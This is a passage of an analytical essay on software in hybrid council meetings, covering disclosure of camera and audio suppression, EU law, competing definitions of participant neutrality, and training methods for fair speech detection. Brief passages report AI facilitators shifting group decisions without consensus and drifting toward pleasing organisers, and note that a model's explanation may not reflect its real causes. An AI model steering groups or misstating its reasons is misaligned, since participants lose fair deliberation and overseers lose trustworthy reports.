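A standing notice is easy to provide, but Hale can't use it to find out whether the system did anything to a particular remark. A live indicator shows this while there is still time to repeat the remark. A log lets people look for patterns later, such as whether the camera skipped Pratt more often than Dunne.

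Logs and indicators are seriously limited because they can report only what the software detected. If the detector recognised that Pratt was speaking but the two-second rule kept the camera on Dunne, the log can include both facts. If the detector never recognised his speech, the log shows him as silent. The log would then show the fewest problems for the people whom the software recognises least well. Only the unprocessed record, or somebody who was in the room, can reveal these errors.

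However, keeping the unprocessed record also has drawbacks. Microphones pick up whispered asides, and the sound a suppressor removes from a home office may include a family argument. Hale also can't listen to the whole meeting again before voting. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the original for a fixed period and let participants open a short clip of a disputed turn, though auditors would need wider access.

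### Who should find out

The system can tell the listener, the speaker, or the whole group that it has suppressed a contribution. When it keeps Hale from hearing something Pratt said, Pratt is the best person to warn live, because he knows what he said and can repeat it in a second once he learns that Hale missed it. Hale doesn't know what was missing and would have to interrupt the meeting to ask.

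If the system messaged both of them privately, no one else would know about the problem, whereas an open announcement would make it common knowledge. But ten announcements about Pratt's voice could make him look like the problem, so the council might prefer private warnings for small losses and open ones for anything that could affect the vote.

The table applies this to what happened at the council meeting.

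| What went wrong | Could a log show it? | Useful disclosure | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera stayed on Dunne during "the limit's eighteen" | Yes, if the detector noticed Pratt | Live warning to Pratt | He repeats the figure |
| Hale didn't see Pratt shake his head | No, because the software looks only for speech | Notice to everyone that the camera ignores silent reactions | Hale asks for a wide shot |
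| The suppressor clipped the ends of Pratt's sentences | Only in part, because it classed them as noise | Live warning to Pratt, and a clip of the original for Hale | He speaks closer to the microphone |
| Hale didn't hear the murmur after Vu spoke | The removed sound, but not what it meant | Notice to everyone that remote listeners don't hear the room | The chair describes the reaction |
| The program moved the meeting on to costs | Yes | Reason on the shared screen | Ibarra asks to hear the fire chief first |
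| The summary dropped Ibarra's condition | Not unless someone compares it with the transcript | Draft to Ibarra, linked to the recording | Ibarra restores the condition |

A notice could cover several of these problems in three sentences: "The camera switches only to people who speak for at least two seconds. Remote members may not hear quiet speech or reactions in the room. The summary is automatic and may leave out conditions or objections." Adding it would take almost no effort, and Hale would at least know what to ask about.

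The prompt about costs is the easiest case. Everyone saw it, so the program didn't need to reveal that it had intervened, but giving its reason would still have helped. The message "Time is short" gave Ibarra little to argue with. If the screen had shown "the fire chief's item has run four minutes over", Ibarra could have argued that an ambulance route was worth four more minutes.

The explanation a language model gives after making a choice may not be the real cause of that choice. A facilitator program should therefore log the inputs and rules that produced a prompt, such as the clock and the agenda, along with the model's explanation.

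### Showing a group its own imbalance

A system could instead display who has been talking and let the group's members decide what to do. Shen and colleagues review several such displays. Second Messenger showed participation live, Meeting Mediator measured it with wearable sensors, Conversation Balance showed the group its turn-taking, and MeetingCoach gave people a dashboard after the meeting.

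Showing people a chart of how much each of them has talked leaves the judgement with them. If one person is talking most because everyone is asking her questions, they can ignore the chart. A facilitator program might tell her to give someone else a turn.

The difficulty, as Shen and colleagues point out, is that quiet people still have to speak up for themselves. When DiMicco, Pandolfo and Bender tested a shared display of speaking time in 2004, people who had been talking a lot cut back, but those who had been talking little did not talk more. A chart can give Pratt more chances to speak, but that doesn't mean he will be more willing to contradict a local baker in public.

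Researchers disagree about whether to show such feedback to everyone. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* ultimately favours a shared display, whereas Shen and colleagues cite research in which private prompts worked better than public ones and people liked them more. Both could be right if public displays are better at restraining talkative people and private prompts are better at encouraging quiet ones, but that explanation still needs a direct test.

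Visible monitoring may also discourage the disagreement that a deliberating group needs. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* warns that being monitored can make people more cautious and more inclined to say what an authority seems to value. It also cites research showing that people's comfort with participation nudges depends on whether the system gives them only information, an explanation or control. Council members might therefore accept a speaking-time chart more readily if they could vote to turn it off.

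A display can also repeat the errors of the software behind it. Suppose Pratt speaks six times but the detector registers only three. The chart shows him as one of the quietest people in the room, and a well-meaning colleague urges him to take part more, even though he has already done his share.

For a hybrid meeting, a better chart would show how many of each person's turns reached the remote members, such as "Dunne: 9 of 9; Pratt: 3 of 6". The original detector has no record of the turns it missed, so the clerk would have to count turns in the chamber, or the council would need a separate microphone at each seat. The members could then decide whether to move a microphone, change the software or ask Pratt to sit nearer the front.

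### What European law requires in December 2026

Two European Union laws seem relevant. They wouldn't normally apply to a council in California, so suppose the same meeting took place in Ireland.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four duties:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
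- Providers of systems that generate or manipulate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made or altered them.

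Each of these rules has an exception for certain law enforcement uses. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, under an EU amendment published on EUR-Lex. That extension has ended. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

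The European Commission's guidelines explain how it understands these duties, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The table shows how the duties apply to the council's software.

| System | What Article 50 probably requires |
|---|---|
| Speaker-tracking camera | Nothing, because it selects and arranges existing images |
| Noise suppressor | Nothing, as long as it doesn't change the meaning |
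| Program that posts prompts | People must know that it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Transcript | Nothing |
| Automatic summary | A machine-readable mark, plus a disclosure in some cases if the council publishes it |

The camera is exempt because, in the Commission's view, the marking duty doesn't cover systems that only select or rank existing content. The guidelines also exempt minor cropping and noise reduction that improves clarity without changing the content's meaning or substance. A generative noise suppressor that turned "eighteen" into "eighty" would change the meaning, so it might not qualify for the exemption. The Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment.

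The rules are stricter for summaries, but the mark shows only that AI generated the text. Hale wouldn't learn from it that Ibarra's support had a condition. If the council published the summary to inform the public, it would also have to disclose the AI's role, unless a person had properly reviewed the text, with more than a superficial grammar check, and somebody took editorial responsibility for it.

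The facilitator program probably interacts directly with people, because it responds to their discussion and prompts them to reply. The council would have to make clear that the program was an AI, but would not have to explain why it had moved on to costs. If the program sent its suggested speaking order only to the chair, who then read out the names, the disclosure duty would probably not apply. The Commission excludes cases in which another person passes on the AI's output, although it warns providers not to use nominal human involvement to avoid disclosure.

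The Commission's guidelines also expect AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If regulators treated a commercial version of Shen and colleagues' system as an agent, a character like Bob would be expected to reveal whom it was acting for, which could defeat the system's purpose of protecting the speaker.

Software that tried to recover silent reactions could fall under the rules on emotion recognition. Detecting that Pratt shook his head should be acceptable, but inferring from it that he was angry would be emotion recognition. The AI Act generally prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even when it is disclosed. The Act's stricter rules for listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and the list doesn't include choosing whom people see or hear in a meeting.

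Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that recommend content to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ranking options, it must let users switch between them easily in the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

X therefore has to explain in general terms why Hale sees Dunne's post first. But a video call among councillors and invited speakers isn't an online platform under the Act, which defines one as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. If the council posted a recording on a video platform, Article 27 would cover why the platform recommended it, but not why the camera had left Pratt out.

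Neither law, then, requires the council or its suppliers to say which speakers the software selected or suppressed. The laws also differ on where the disclosures they require can appear. Article 27 lets platforms put the explanation in their terms and conditions, while the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 say that a disclosure found only there is not enough, because users often don't read the terms.

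European data protection law might help Pratt more. It gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include recordings of their voice. He could ask the council for the original recording of his remarks, if it had kept one, and for the processed version sent to Hale. But the council would probably vote before he received them.

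## What neutrality toward participants can mean

The council could learn from a good enough log that its camera missed 30 percent of what Pratt said. To decide whether that was unfair, members would also need a standard for how the software should treat people. Participant neutrality means treating participants alike in a stated respect, and at least six respects are worth considering. These respects often conflict, so a supplier that promises "neutral" software hasn't promised anything definite until it says which one it means.

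### Four speakers and one camera

Suppose that Dunne, Vu, Ibarra and Pratt speak for an hour between them. The camera gives a close-up to anyone it detects speaking and shows the whole room the rest of the time. If person $i$ speaks for $S_i$ minutes and the camera detects a share $d_i$ of that speech, the person's time in close-up is

$$E_i = d_i S_i$$

The table uses invented figures. All turns are equally long, so a person's miss rate is simply $m_i = 1 - d_i$.

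| | Minutes speaking | Detection rate | Minutes in close-up | Share of speech | Share of close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunne | 30 | 98% | 29.4 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Vu | 15 | 95% | 14.25 | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| Ibarra | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Pratt | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 8.3% | 6.2% |

Pratt's share falls from 8.3 to 6.2 percent. Dunne's rises because the camera misses less of her speech than of other people's. Over the whole hour the camera detects 93.6 percent of speech, but that high overall rate doesn't show these differences between speakers.

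### Blindness to identity

One standard is that the system should respond to a contribution in the same way whoever makes it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "uniform neutrality" and write it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

Here $M$ is the system, $x$ is the input, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of background information, for example about two different users. A chatbot that meets this standard gives equally informative answers about where to register to vote in a liberal state and in a conservative one.

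A camera that gives priority to the mayor's seat fails the test, but the camera in the table may well pass it, since it has no information about who Pratt is. It misses him because his voice is soft, and that softness is part of the input $x$.

The council could instead count a person's voice and face as part of their identity and require the camera to detect the same words equally often in any voice. This rule is far more demanding, so whoever writes the standard has to say what "identity" includes.

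Blindness can also rule out useful help. If the clerk tells the software that the man in the third row is quiet and needs more amplification, the software is no longer blind to who is speaking. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict between uniform neutrality and personalisation.

### Equal miss rates

Another standard requires the system to miss everyone equally often:

$$m_i = m_j \quad \text{for all participants } i \text{ and } j$$

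If the camera detected everyone at the same rate $d$, that rate would cancel out of each person's share:

$$\frac{dS_i}{\sum_j dS_j} = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

Pratt would be back to 8.3 percent, his share of the speech.

The supplier could also achieve this by making the camera worse. If it detected only 70 percent of everyone's speech, total close-up time would fall to 42 minutes and Pratt's share would rise to 8.3 percent, but he would still get only 3.5 minutes. Philosophers call this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. A sensible version of the standard would therefore also set a maximum miss rate.

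Equal miss rates can still affect participants unequally. If the system misses 10 percent of everyone's turns, a point that Pratt makes once has a 10 percent chance of being lost, while a point that Dunne makes in three separate turns has a 0.1 percent chance, if the misses are independent.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, apply a similar standard to text. They require summaries to represent speakers with equal accuracy regardless of party, language or when they spoke. To test this, they had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

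People who spoke in the middle of a debate tended to fare worse in the summaries, and two small models left many of them out entirely. Left-of-centre parties did better than others, mainly because the summaries omitted less of what they said. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change the bias related to speaking order, so an instruction to be neutral doesn't show that the resulting summary is neutral.

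A summary with a low miss rate can also misrepresent participants. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard similarity measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the paraphrase scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.50. The swapped summary mentions all three men, so a simple count of missing speakers would be zero. It therefore makes sense to measure omission and misrepresentation separately, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

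### Equal exposure

Equal exposure gives each of the $n$ participants the same amount of attention:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_j$$

With four speakers, Pratt would get 25 percent of the close-up time. *FairTalk* (2025), which describes a tool for balancing participation in video calls, treats an equal share, $1/N$, as each person's ideal for both speaking turns and speaking time. Its turn count excludes listener responses of a second or less, such as "mm-hm". A one-second objection like "the limit's eighteen" could easily be mistaken for one of these and left out.

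Giving every participant equal camera time leads to strange results. If the camera shows only people who are speaking, each person can have at most five minutes, because Pratt speaks for only five. The remaining 40 minutes would be wide shots, and the camera would miss 83 percent of Dunne's speech, 67 percent of Vu's, 50 percent of Ibarra's and none of Pratt's. Giving everyone 15 minutes instead would mean showing Pratt in silence for ten minutes while other people talk.

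A camera that shows only people who are speaking therefore cannot satisfy both this standard and equal miss rates unless everyone speaks for the same length of time or the camera never shows a close-up.

Equality indices can also blur the difference between what software does and what people do. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) measures unevenness by adding up how far each member's speaking time is from the group's average. For the council, that sum is

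$$|30-15| + |15-15| + |10-15| + |5-15| = 30 \text{ minutes}$$

The same calculation for close-up time gives 31.15 minutes. The camera removed 30 percent of Pratt's exposure, but the index rose by only 4 percent, because nearly all the unevenness comes from how long each person spoke.

### Exposure proportional to speech

Under this standard, everyone gets the same amount of exposure for each minute they speak:

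$$\frac{E_i}{S_i} = \frac{E_j}{S_j} \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

In the council example, this gives the same answer as equal miss rates, but the two differ once a camera also shows people who are silent. The camera could miss a minute and a half of Pratt's speech, then show him listening for just as long. His total would be right, but Hale still wouldn't have seen him make his point.

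The standard also rewards people for talking more. If Dunne spoke for 45 minutes of the hour, she would be entitled to three quarters of the close-ups.

Research on search engines and other ranking systems has dealt with a similar choice. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, showed how to build a ranking that is as useful as possible to the reader while meeting a chosen rule about exposure. One of their rules gives groups equal average exposure, and another makes exposure proportional to usefulness. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), the equal-exposure rule assumes that measured performance doesn't reflect people's true effort. The proportional rule makes more sense if the measurements are trustworthy.

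In the council's case, 8.3 percent seems fair if Pratt spoke for only five minutes because he had said all he wanted to say. But if he gave up because Dunne kept interrupting him, proportional exposure passes the effect of her interruptions on to Hale.

### Equal treatment of opposed views

A system can also aim to treat positions alike, rather than people. Let $x$ be a contribution on one side of a question and $x'$ a matching contribution on the other, equally long, clear and well supported. If $h$ measures how much prominence the system gives a contribution, such as the number of words about it in the summary, the standard is

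$$h(x) = h(x')$$

Deliberation software sometimes implements this kind of neutrality as a list of prohibitions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) prompts a language model not to advocate for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, try to make the user less extreme, or invent counterarguments just to challenge the user. These rules are reasonable, but a model could follow all of them and still ask one side harder questions. To detect that, someone has to compare how it responds to matching contributions from each side.

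Participants' claims are seldom equally well supported. Dunne says forty-ton trucks cross the bridge every day, and Pratt says the limit is eighteen tons. A summary that gave their views on the bridge's strength equal space, without checking the limit, would present a factual question as a difference of opinion. Fisher and colleagues discuss this danger as "both-sidesism", or treating less credible views as equally valid.

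The software also has to decide what the sides are. Vu wants the bridge closed, Ibarra wants it closed on one condition, and Pratt has corrected a figure without saying what the council should do. If a summary gives half its space to each side of the closure question, Pratt's correction may not belong in either half.

### No change in the decision

The last standard looks only at the outcome. A system is neutral if the group is exactly as likely to reach each possible decision $D = d$ with it as without it:

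$$P(D = d \mid \text{system}) = P(D = d \mid \text{no system}) \quad \text{for every } d$$

Neutrality can mean a ban on steering. The facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested would violate this ban, because they appeared to shift money between charities without raising consensus.

But the standard also forbids improvements. If better sound lets Hale hear about the weight limit, and Hale changes sides as a result, the better sound has changed the decision, even though most people would say the meeting worked as it should.

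The meaning of "no system" is also unclear. Without this software, Hale might have listened by telephone, watched pictures chosen by a human operator, driven to the chamber or missed the meeting. Each gives a different baseline. Alexa Zellentin, a political philosopher writing in *Les ateliers de l'éthique* (2009), discusses the same problem for governments that try to affect all their citizens' ways of life equally. Equal impact only protects whatever existed before, unless there is an independent reason to care about the baseline.

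Participants' impressions can't replace these standards. Tessler and colleagues report that people in the Habermas Machine experiments perceived its statements as more impartial than those by human mediators, but this doesn't show that they were more impartial. Impressions also depend on the role the AI plays. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, by Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026), an AI mediator privately asked each of 12 students for their reasons, then posted an anonymous synthesis. The students described it as neutral while it was organising their views. When they imagined it advising or challenging them, they worried about its neutrality and about who would be responsible for the decision.

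### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. They give several reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, so it favours some viewpoints over others.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
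- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- Models learn from biased data and human feedback. Their output also varies, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer.

The point about values is correct, but it weakens the case for neutrality less than it seems to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* explains that a neutrality principle based on values such as equality can't require neutrality about all values. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, accepts this and calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people can adopt for reasons that aren't neutral. A country might stay out of its neighbours' quarrel to protect its friendship with a third country. Similarly, a council can treat speakers alike because it believes in equal citizenship, without pretending to have no values.

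Most of the other reasons apply more to neutrality between political positions than to equal miss rates. A camera can detect Dunne and Pratt equally reliably without anyone having to find a midpoint between their views, and someone with a recording can check whether it does. The point about doing nothing is harder to answer, because even a camera with perfect detection leaves Dunne with six times as much exposure as Pratt.

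In the council example, Pratt gets 8.3 percent of the close-ups under equal miss rates and 25 percent under equal exposure, so no camera can meet both standards, however well its makers train it.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Several have rough equivalents in a meeting. A chatbot can refuse to answer a question, and a camera can stay on a wide shot instead of selecting whom to show. A chatbot can present all reasonable viewpoints, and so can a summary. But another of the eight, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's bias, would be a bad idea for meetings. It would treat every councillor alike by giving each a version of the discussion that suited them, which would destroy their common ground.

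Even approximate neutrality requires a standard to aim for, and equal miss rates and equal exposure require different shares for Pratt. Raising Pratt's share from 6.2 to 8.3 percent brings the camera closer to both standards. Above 8.3 percent, getting closer to one means moving away from the other. The council can therefore correct the camera's errors without first settling what fairness is, and needs to choose between the two standards only if it wants to raise Pratt's share above 8.3 percent.

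### Neutral procedures and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a neutral state needs neutral intentions, procedures or effects. Patten's main example of the difference is a philanthropist funding two worthy projects. Giving each project the same amount of money treats them equally, while giving each what it needs to be equally successful equalises the effects and usually requires unequal amounts.

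Patten thinks neutral intentions are too weak a standard. A government might give one church special privileges solely to strengthen state authority, without believing the church's teachings. The policy would favor one religion even though the government's reasons were neutral between religions. Similarly, a noise suppressor isn't neutral just because its engineers have no opinion about the bridge.

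Neutral effects, on the other hand, are too much to ask. Even freedom of speech and religion makes it harder for unpopular ways of life to survive. Defenders of state neutrality usually set this version of neutrality aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also cites Wall's argument that they do so too quickly.

Patten defends neutrality of treatment instead. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The town has still treated both sports equally.

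The council gave Pratt the floor so that members could hear him, so the relevant treatment is whether his words reach them. By that measure, the council has treated him worse than Dunne, even though the noise suppressor applies the same settings to everyone and just happens to work badly for quiet people. The cricketers' case is different because the town never promised them a match.

Zellentin imagines a school that has a good, neutral reason to introduce a uniform, which could be any colour. The principal picks red, which some of the children hate. Zellentin thinks a disadvantage like this matters morally if it is avoidable, if it keeps falling on the same people, and if those people had no fair chance to argue for something else. All three could easily be true of Pratt. A different threshold might keep his consonants and let through only a little more ventilation noise, the suppressor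 clips his speech at every meeting, and nobody asked him before the council bought it.

The purpose of a contest also affects which inequalities are acceptable. Zellentin discusses two examples from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. A referee who applies the rules equally expects the better team to win. A father who stays out of a fight between his children lets the weaker one lose. Staying out may be fine if the children are testing who is stronger, but not if they are deciding who gets a toy. In a deliberation, better reasons are supposed to have more influence, so a neutral system should try to keep people from winning by being loud, rather than try to make every argument equally successful.

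### Whether equal treatment entrenches power

A critic could object that equal treatment helps people who already have power. If a mayor and a junior clerk have the same right to speak, the clerk may still stay quiet for fear of the consequences. On this view, fair software should favor the weaker person.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues provides a limited test. Its 96 participants, in groups of three seniors and one junior, discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one, and juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, half of the groups had a model that questioned the emerging consensus every eight messages, and the other half had a version that also relayed the junior's private messages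 as if they were its own.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The critic is right that equal access doesn't guarantee equal influence. Anyone could post in the chat, but groups followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. But three people will usually outvote one even when nobody has power over anyone else. The experiment had no groups with a three-to-one split and equal ranks, so it can't show how much of the 80 percent came from power.

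A program that always questions the emerging consensus doesn't treat opposed views alike, and juniors were more satisfied when they had it. The private channel departed further from equal treatment by giving only one person a privilege, and it backfired. Seniors often disregarded the AI's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. A junior whose argument was in the message felt ignored too. Juniors even rated the AI as less fair when it relayed their messages (4.0 out of 7, compared with 5.6). They wrote somewhat longer messages with the private channel, but no more of them, and the increase in length was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

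Only 12 juniors tried each version, all the participants were Korean, and the power was simulated, so the results may not hold for a real council. They do suggest that both sides of this argument are too simple. If a group facilitator followed the rule against inventing counterarguments in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, it could not use the intervention that juniors liked. But helping the weaker person more can make things worse, particularly if it takes away their authorship. Pratt would probably gain more from a working microphone than from a program that makes his point for him.

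### Relevance, expertise and bad faith

Hardly anyone thinks that every contribution deserves equal attention. Patten treats neutrality as a reason that has real weight but that stronger reasons can override. On that approach, a council can depart from equal treatment only if it has a good enough reason.

**Relevance** is the least controversial ground. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives a formula for making two groups' exposure proportional to their average usefulness $U$:

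$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{U(A)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{U(B)}$$

The difficulty is defining $U$. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) uses the word "merit" and leaves its definition to the application. Ibarra's question about ambulances scores low if the facilitator program measures relevance by how closely a remark fits the agenda item on costs. But it may be the most relevant remark of the evening if the program measures relevance by whether the answer could change someone's vote, since her support depends on the answer.

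Even with an agreed definition, a ranked list can't always follow the formula. The 2023 paper assumes that the exposure of position $j$ is $1/\log(j+1)$, so the top item gets about 1.6 times as much as the second. Two residents' questions with merits of 51 and 49 deserve almost equal exposure, but one has to go first. If their merits were 90 and 10, the top position would give the better question too little advantage. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* therefore relaxes the rule and only stops items with higher merit from getting more exposure than they deserve.

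**Expertise** justifies extra attention only on some questions. The fire chief knows how long an ambulance would take, and Pratt probably knows more than Dunne about weight limits. But neither the chief nor Pratt is an expert on how much inconvenience the town should accept for a safer bridge. A system that gave Pratt a higher score for being an engineer would also amplify him on that question, where his view should count no more than Dunne's. Displaying "retired engineer" under his name would be a milder measure, because members could decide how much it should count.

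**Bad faith** is the most dangerous ground, because it depends on motives that software can't observe. For a test of chatbots, Fisher and colleagues classed questions about conspiracy theories by their wording. Asking for the arguments for and against a theory counted as good faith, and asking how much longer "they" could keep it secret as bad faith. But a sincere believer might well ask the second question. If Dunne repeats her claim about the trucks after Pratt has corrected her, she may be lying, but she may also not believe him or not have heard him.

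Restricting conduct is safer than judging motives. Patten argues that a state owes no neutrality to a way of life that denies others the freedom it claims for itself. Someone who shouts so that nobody can hear Vu is in a similar position, and has little reason to complain when the chair turns off their microphone to give everyone an equal hearing. That argument doesn't apply to people who wait their turn and say something unpopular.

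### Who may set these grounds

Suppliers know their products' error rates and can fix them, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for keeping miss rates equal. But they have no special authority to decide which remarks about a bridge are relevant. A supplier can now make that decision just by choosing a default setting.

The organisers are an obvious alternative, but they may have a stake in the result. Parisi and colleagues warn that a facilitator's behaviour could shift toward satisfying the organisers instead of the group. For example, council staff who want to finish by nine o'clock may be pleased with a program that classes difficult questions as irrelevant.

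Participants could also make some decisions themselves. On Stanford's deliberation platform, Gelauff and colleagues limit anonymous polls to decisions about process, such as when to change topics. Software flags abusive speech and participants can report it, but a human supervisor considers the cases that need escalating. The software can therefore draw attention to a problem without having the power to judge someone's motives.

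Fisher and colleagues point out a weakness of majority rule when they discuss letting users choose how a chatbot should respond. A majority that can decide what is relevant can vote to stop hearing the minority. For example, Dunne's supporters have a reason to call engineering off topic once it is clear that Pratt's figure hurts her case.

The council could reduce this risk by choosing its rules before it knows what they will apply to. If members adopt a definition of relevance in January for all of that year's meetings, neither Dunne nor Vu can tell whom it will help when the bridge comes up in June. Members would still need a way to appeal during the meeting, because no definition will cover every question. Ibarra could then ask her colleagues to overrule the program and let the fire chief answer.

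## How neutrality could be trained

Developers can't train for neutrality in general, because each definition requires different behaviour. The table pairs definitions with methods that could train a system to meet them.

| What the council wants | A method that aims at it |
|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | Balanced data, or training on the worst-served group's errors |
| Equal or proportional exposure | A constraint on the ranking |
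| Blindness to identity | Pairs of examples that differ only in who is speaking |
| Equal treatment of opposed views | Pairs that differ only in the position taken, or written principles |
| No change in the decision | A reward that compares groups with and without the system |

### Training for the worst-served group

Researchers long blamed unequal error rates in speech recognition mainly on a shortage of varied training data, according to Lin and colleagues. Adding data from people the systems serve badly helps. Hou and colleagues halved the gap for people with Parkinson's disease that way but couldn't close it.

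Bigger models aren't a reliable remedy either. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares three sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The highest error rate for any ethnic group was 4.0 times the lowest in the smallest model and 3.1 times the lowest in the largest. For accents, the same ratio rose from 3.2 to 5.3, because the largest model inserted extra words when people spoke with Indian accents.

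A more direct approach is to change what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$. In practice, the software gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses.

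Suppose a developer has three versions of a speech detector, and 95 percent of the training data comes from people with strong voices. The table shows invented miss rates.

| | Strong voices | Soft voices | Average in the original data | Average in balanced data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% | 30% | **2.45%** | 15.5% | 30% |
| Version B | 2% | 13% | 2.55% | **7.5%** | 13% |
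| Version C | 5% | 11% | 5.3% | 8.0% | **11%** |

Ordinary training leads to A, training on balanced data leads to B, and group DRO leads to C. Group DRO doesn't reward levelling down (making Dunne harder to detect) unless it helps Pratt. But moving from B to C makes results three points worse for people with strong voices and only two points better for people with soft voices, so a council could reasonably prefer B.

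Group DRO can also go wrong when a high loss doesn't mean poor service. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages. Longer recordings tended to produce higher losses, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight, although the software already recognised Spanish well. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased errors in the worst-served language in 7 of 14 settings and average errors in all 14.

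Bartelds and colleagues' version compares groups on similar amounts of audio and slows the growth of weights that are already large. It reduced errors in the worst-served language in all 14 settings, by up to 47 percent. In that best case, errors in Cantonese fell from 97 to 51 per 100 characters, which still makes for a poor transcript.

Pratt could run into the same problem as Spanish. His recordings may have a high loss because the ventilation drowns out his consonants, and extra weight can't recover sounds the microphone didn't pick up.

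Results for accents are mixed too. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tested Whisper on conversations in 26 varieties of English. The largest version of Whisper got 58 percent of words wrong on average. Further training on the average loss reduced this to 27 percent, while group DRO alone reduced it only to 33 percent. A loss that combined both with two other terms had the lowest error rate, 24 percent. But the gap between the best and worst accents was still about 31 points, much the same as after training on the average loss alone.

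### Methods that need no demographic labels

To use group DRO, a developer has to know which group each training example belongs to. For a speaker-tracking camera, software could compute useful groups from the recording, such as faces in profile, people far from the lens or quiet voices. But developers usually have to ask people about their age, ethnicity or speech disorders, and many would rather not say.

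In *How to get the best and fairest performance*, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) avoided this by grouping people according to how their voices sound. They sorted 1,038 people into as many as 100 clusters, using recordings of their smart-speaker commands. For each cluster, they trained a small set of numbers to add to a speech recogniser's internal signals, leaving the recogniser unchanged.

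With 100 clusters, a small version of Whisper got 2.7 percent of characters wrong, down from 3.9 percent. Grouping speakers by gender, age or dialect gave about 2.8 percent, so the labels didn't help. Accuracy improved most for the people the software had served worst. Gaps between demographic groups also generally narrowed, except for Whisper's gap between age groups. With this method, Pratt could benefit from recordings of people who sound like him without anyone noting his age.

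A gap can also narrow for the wrong reason, when a system gets worse for the group it served best. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, trained a detector for the spoken phrase "OK Aura" and randomly blanked out frequency bands during training to keep it from depending on cues tied to particular groups. On a 100-point accuracy score, the gap between age groups fell from 1.3 points to 0.5. They report an 84 percent reduction, but the reduction calculated from these scores is about 60 percent. Most of the change came from people aged 21 to 30, whose score fell from 99.6 to 98.8. The score for people aged 41 to 50 rose only from 98.3 to 98.5. The test included only 47 people, so these small changes are uncertain.

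Developers can also keep a suppressor as it is and change when it runs. In *DENOASR*, Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) cleaned only recordings that seemed hard to understand, which narrowed the gap between men's and women's word error rates. The choice of suppressor mattered, since one of them, when run on every recording, widened the gap for one speech recogniser from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

### Constraining a ranking

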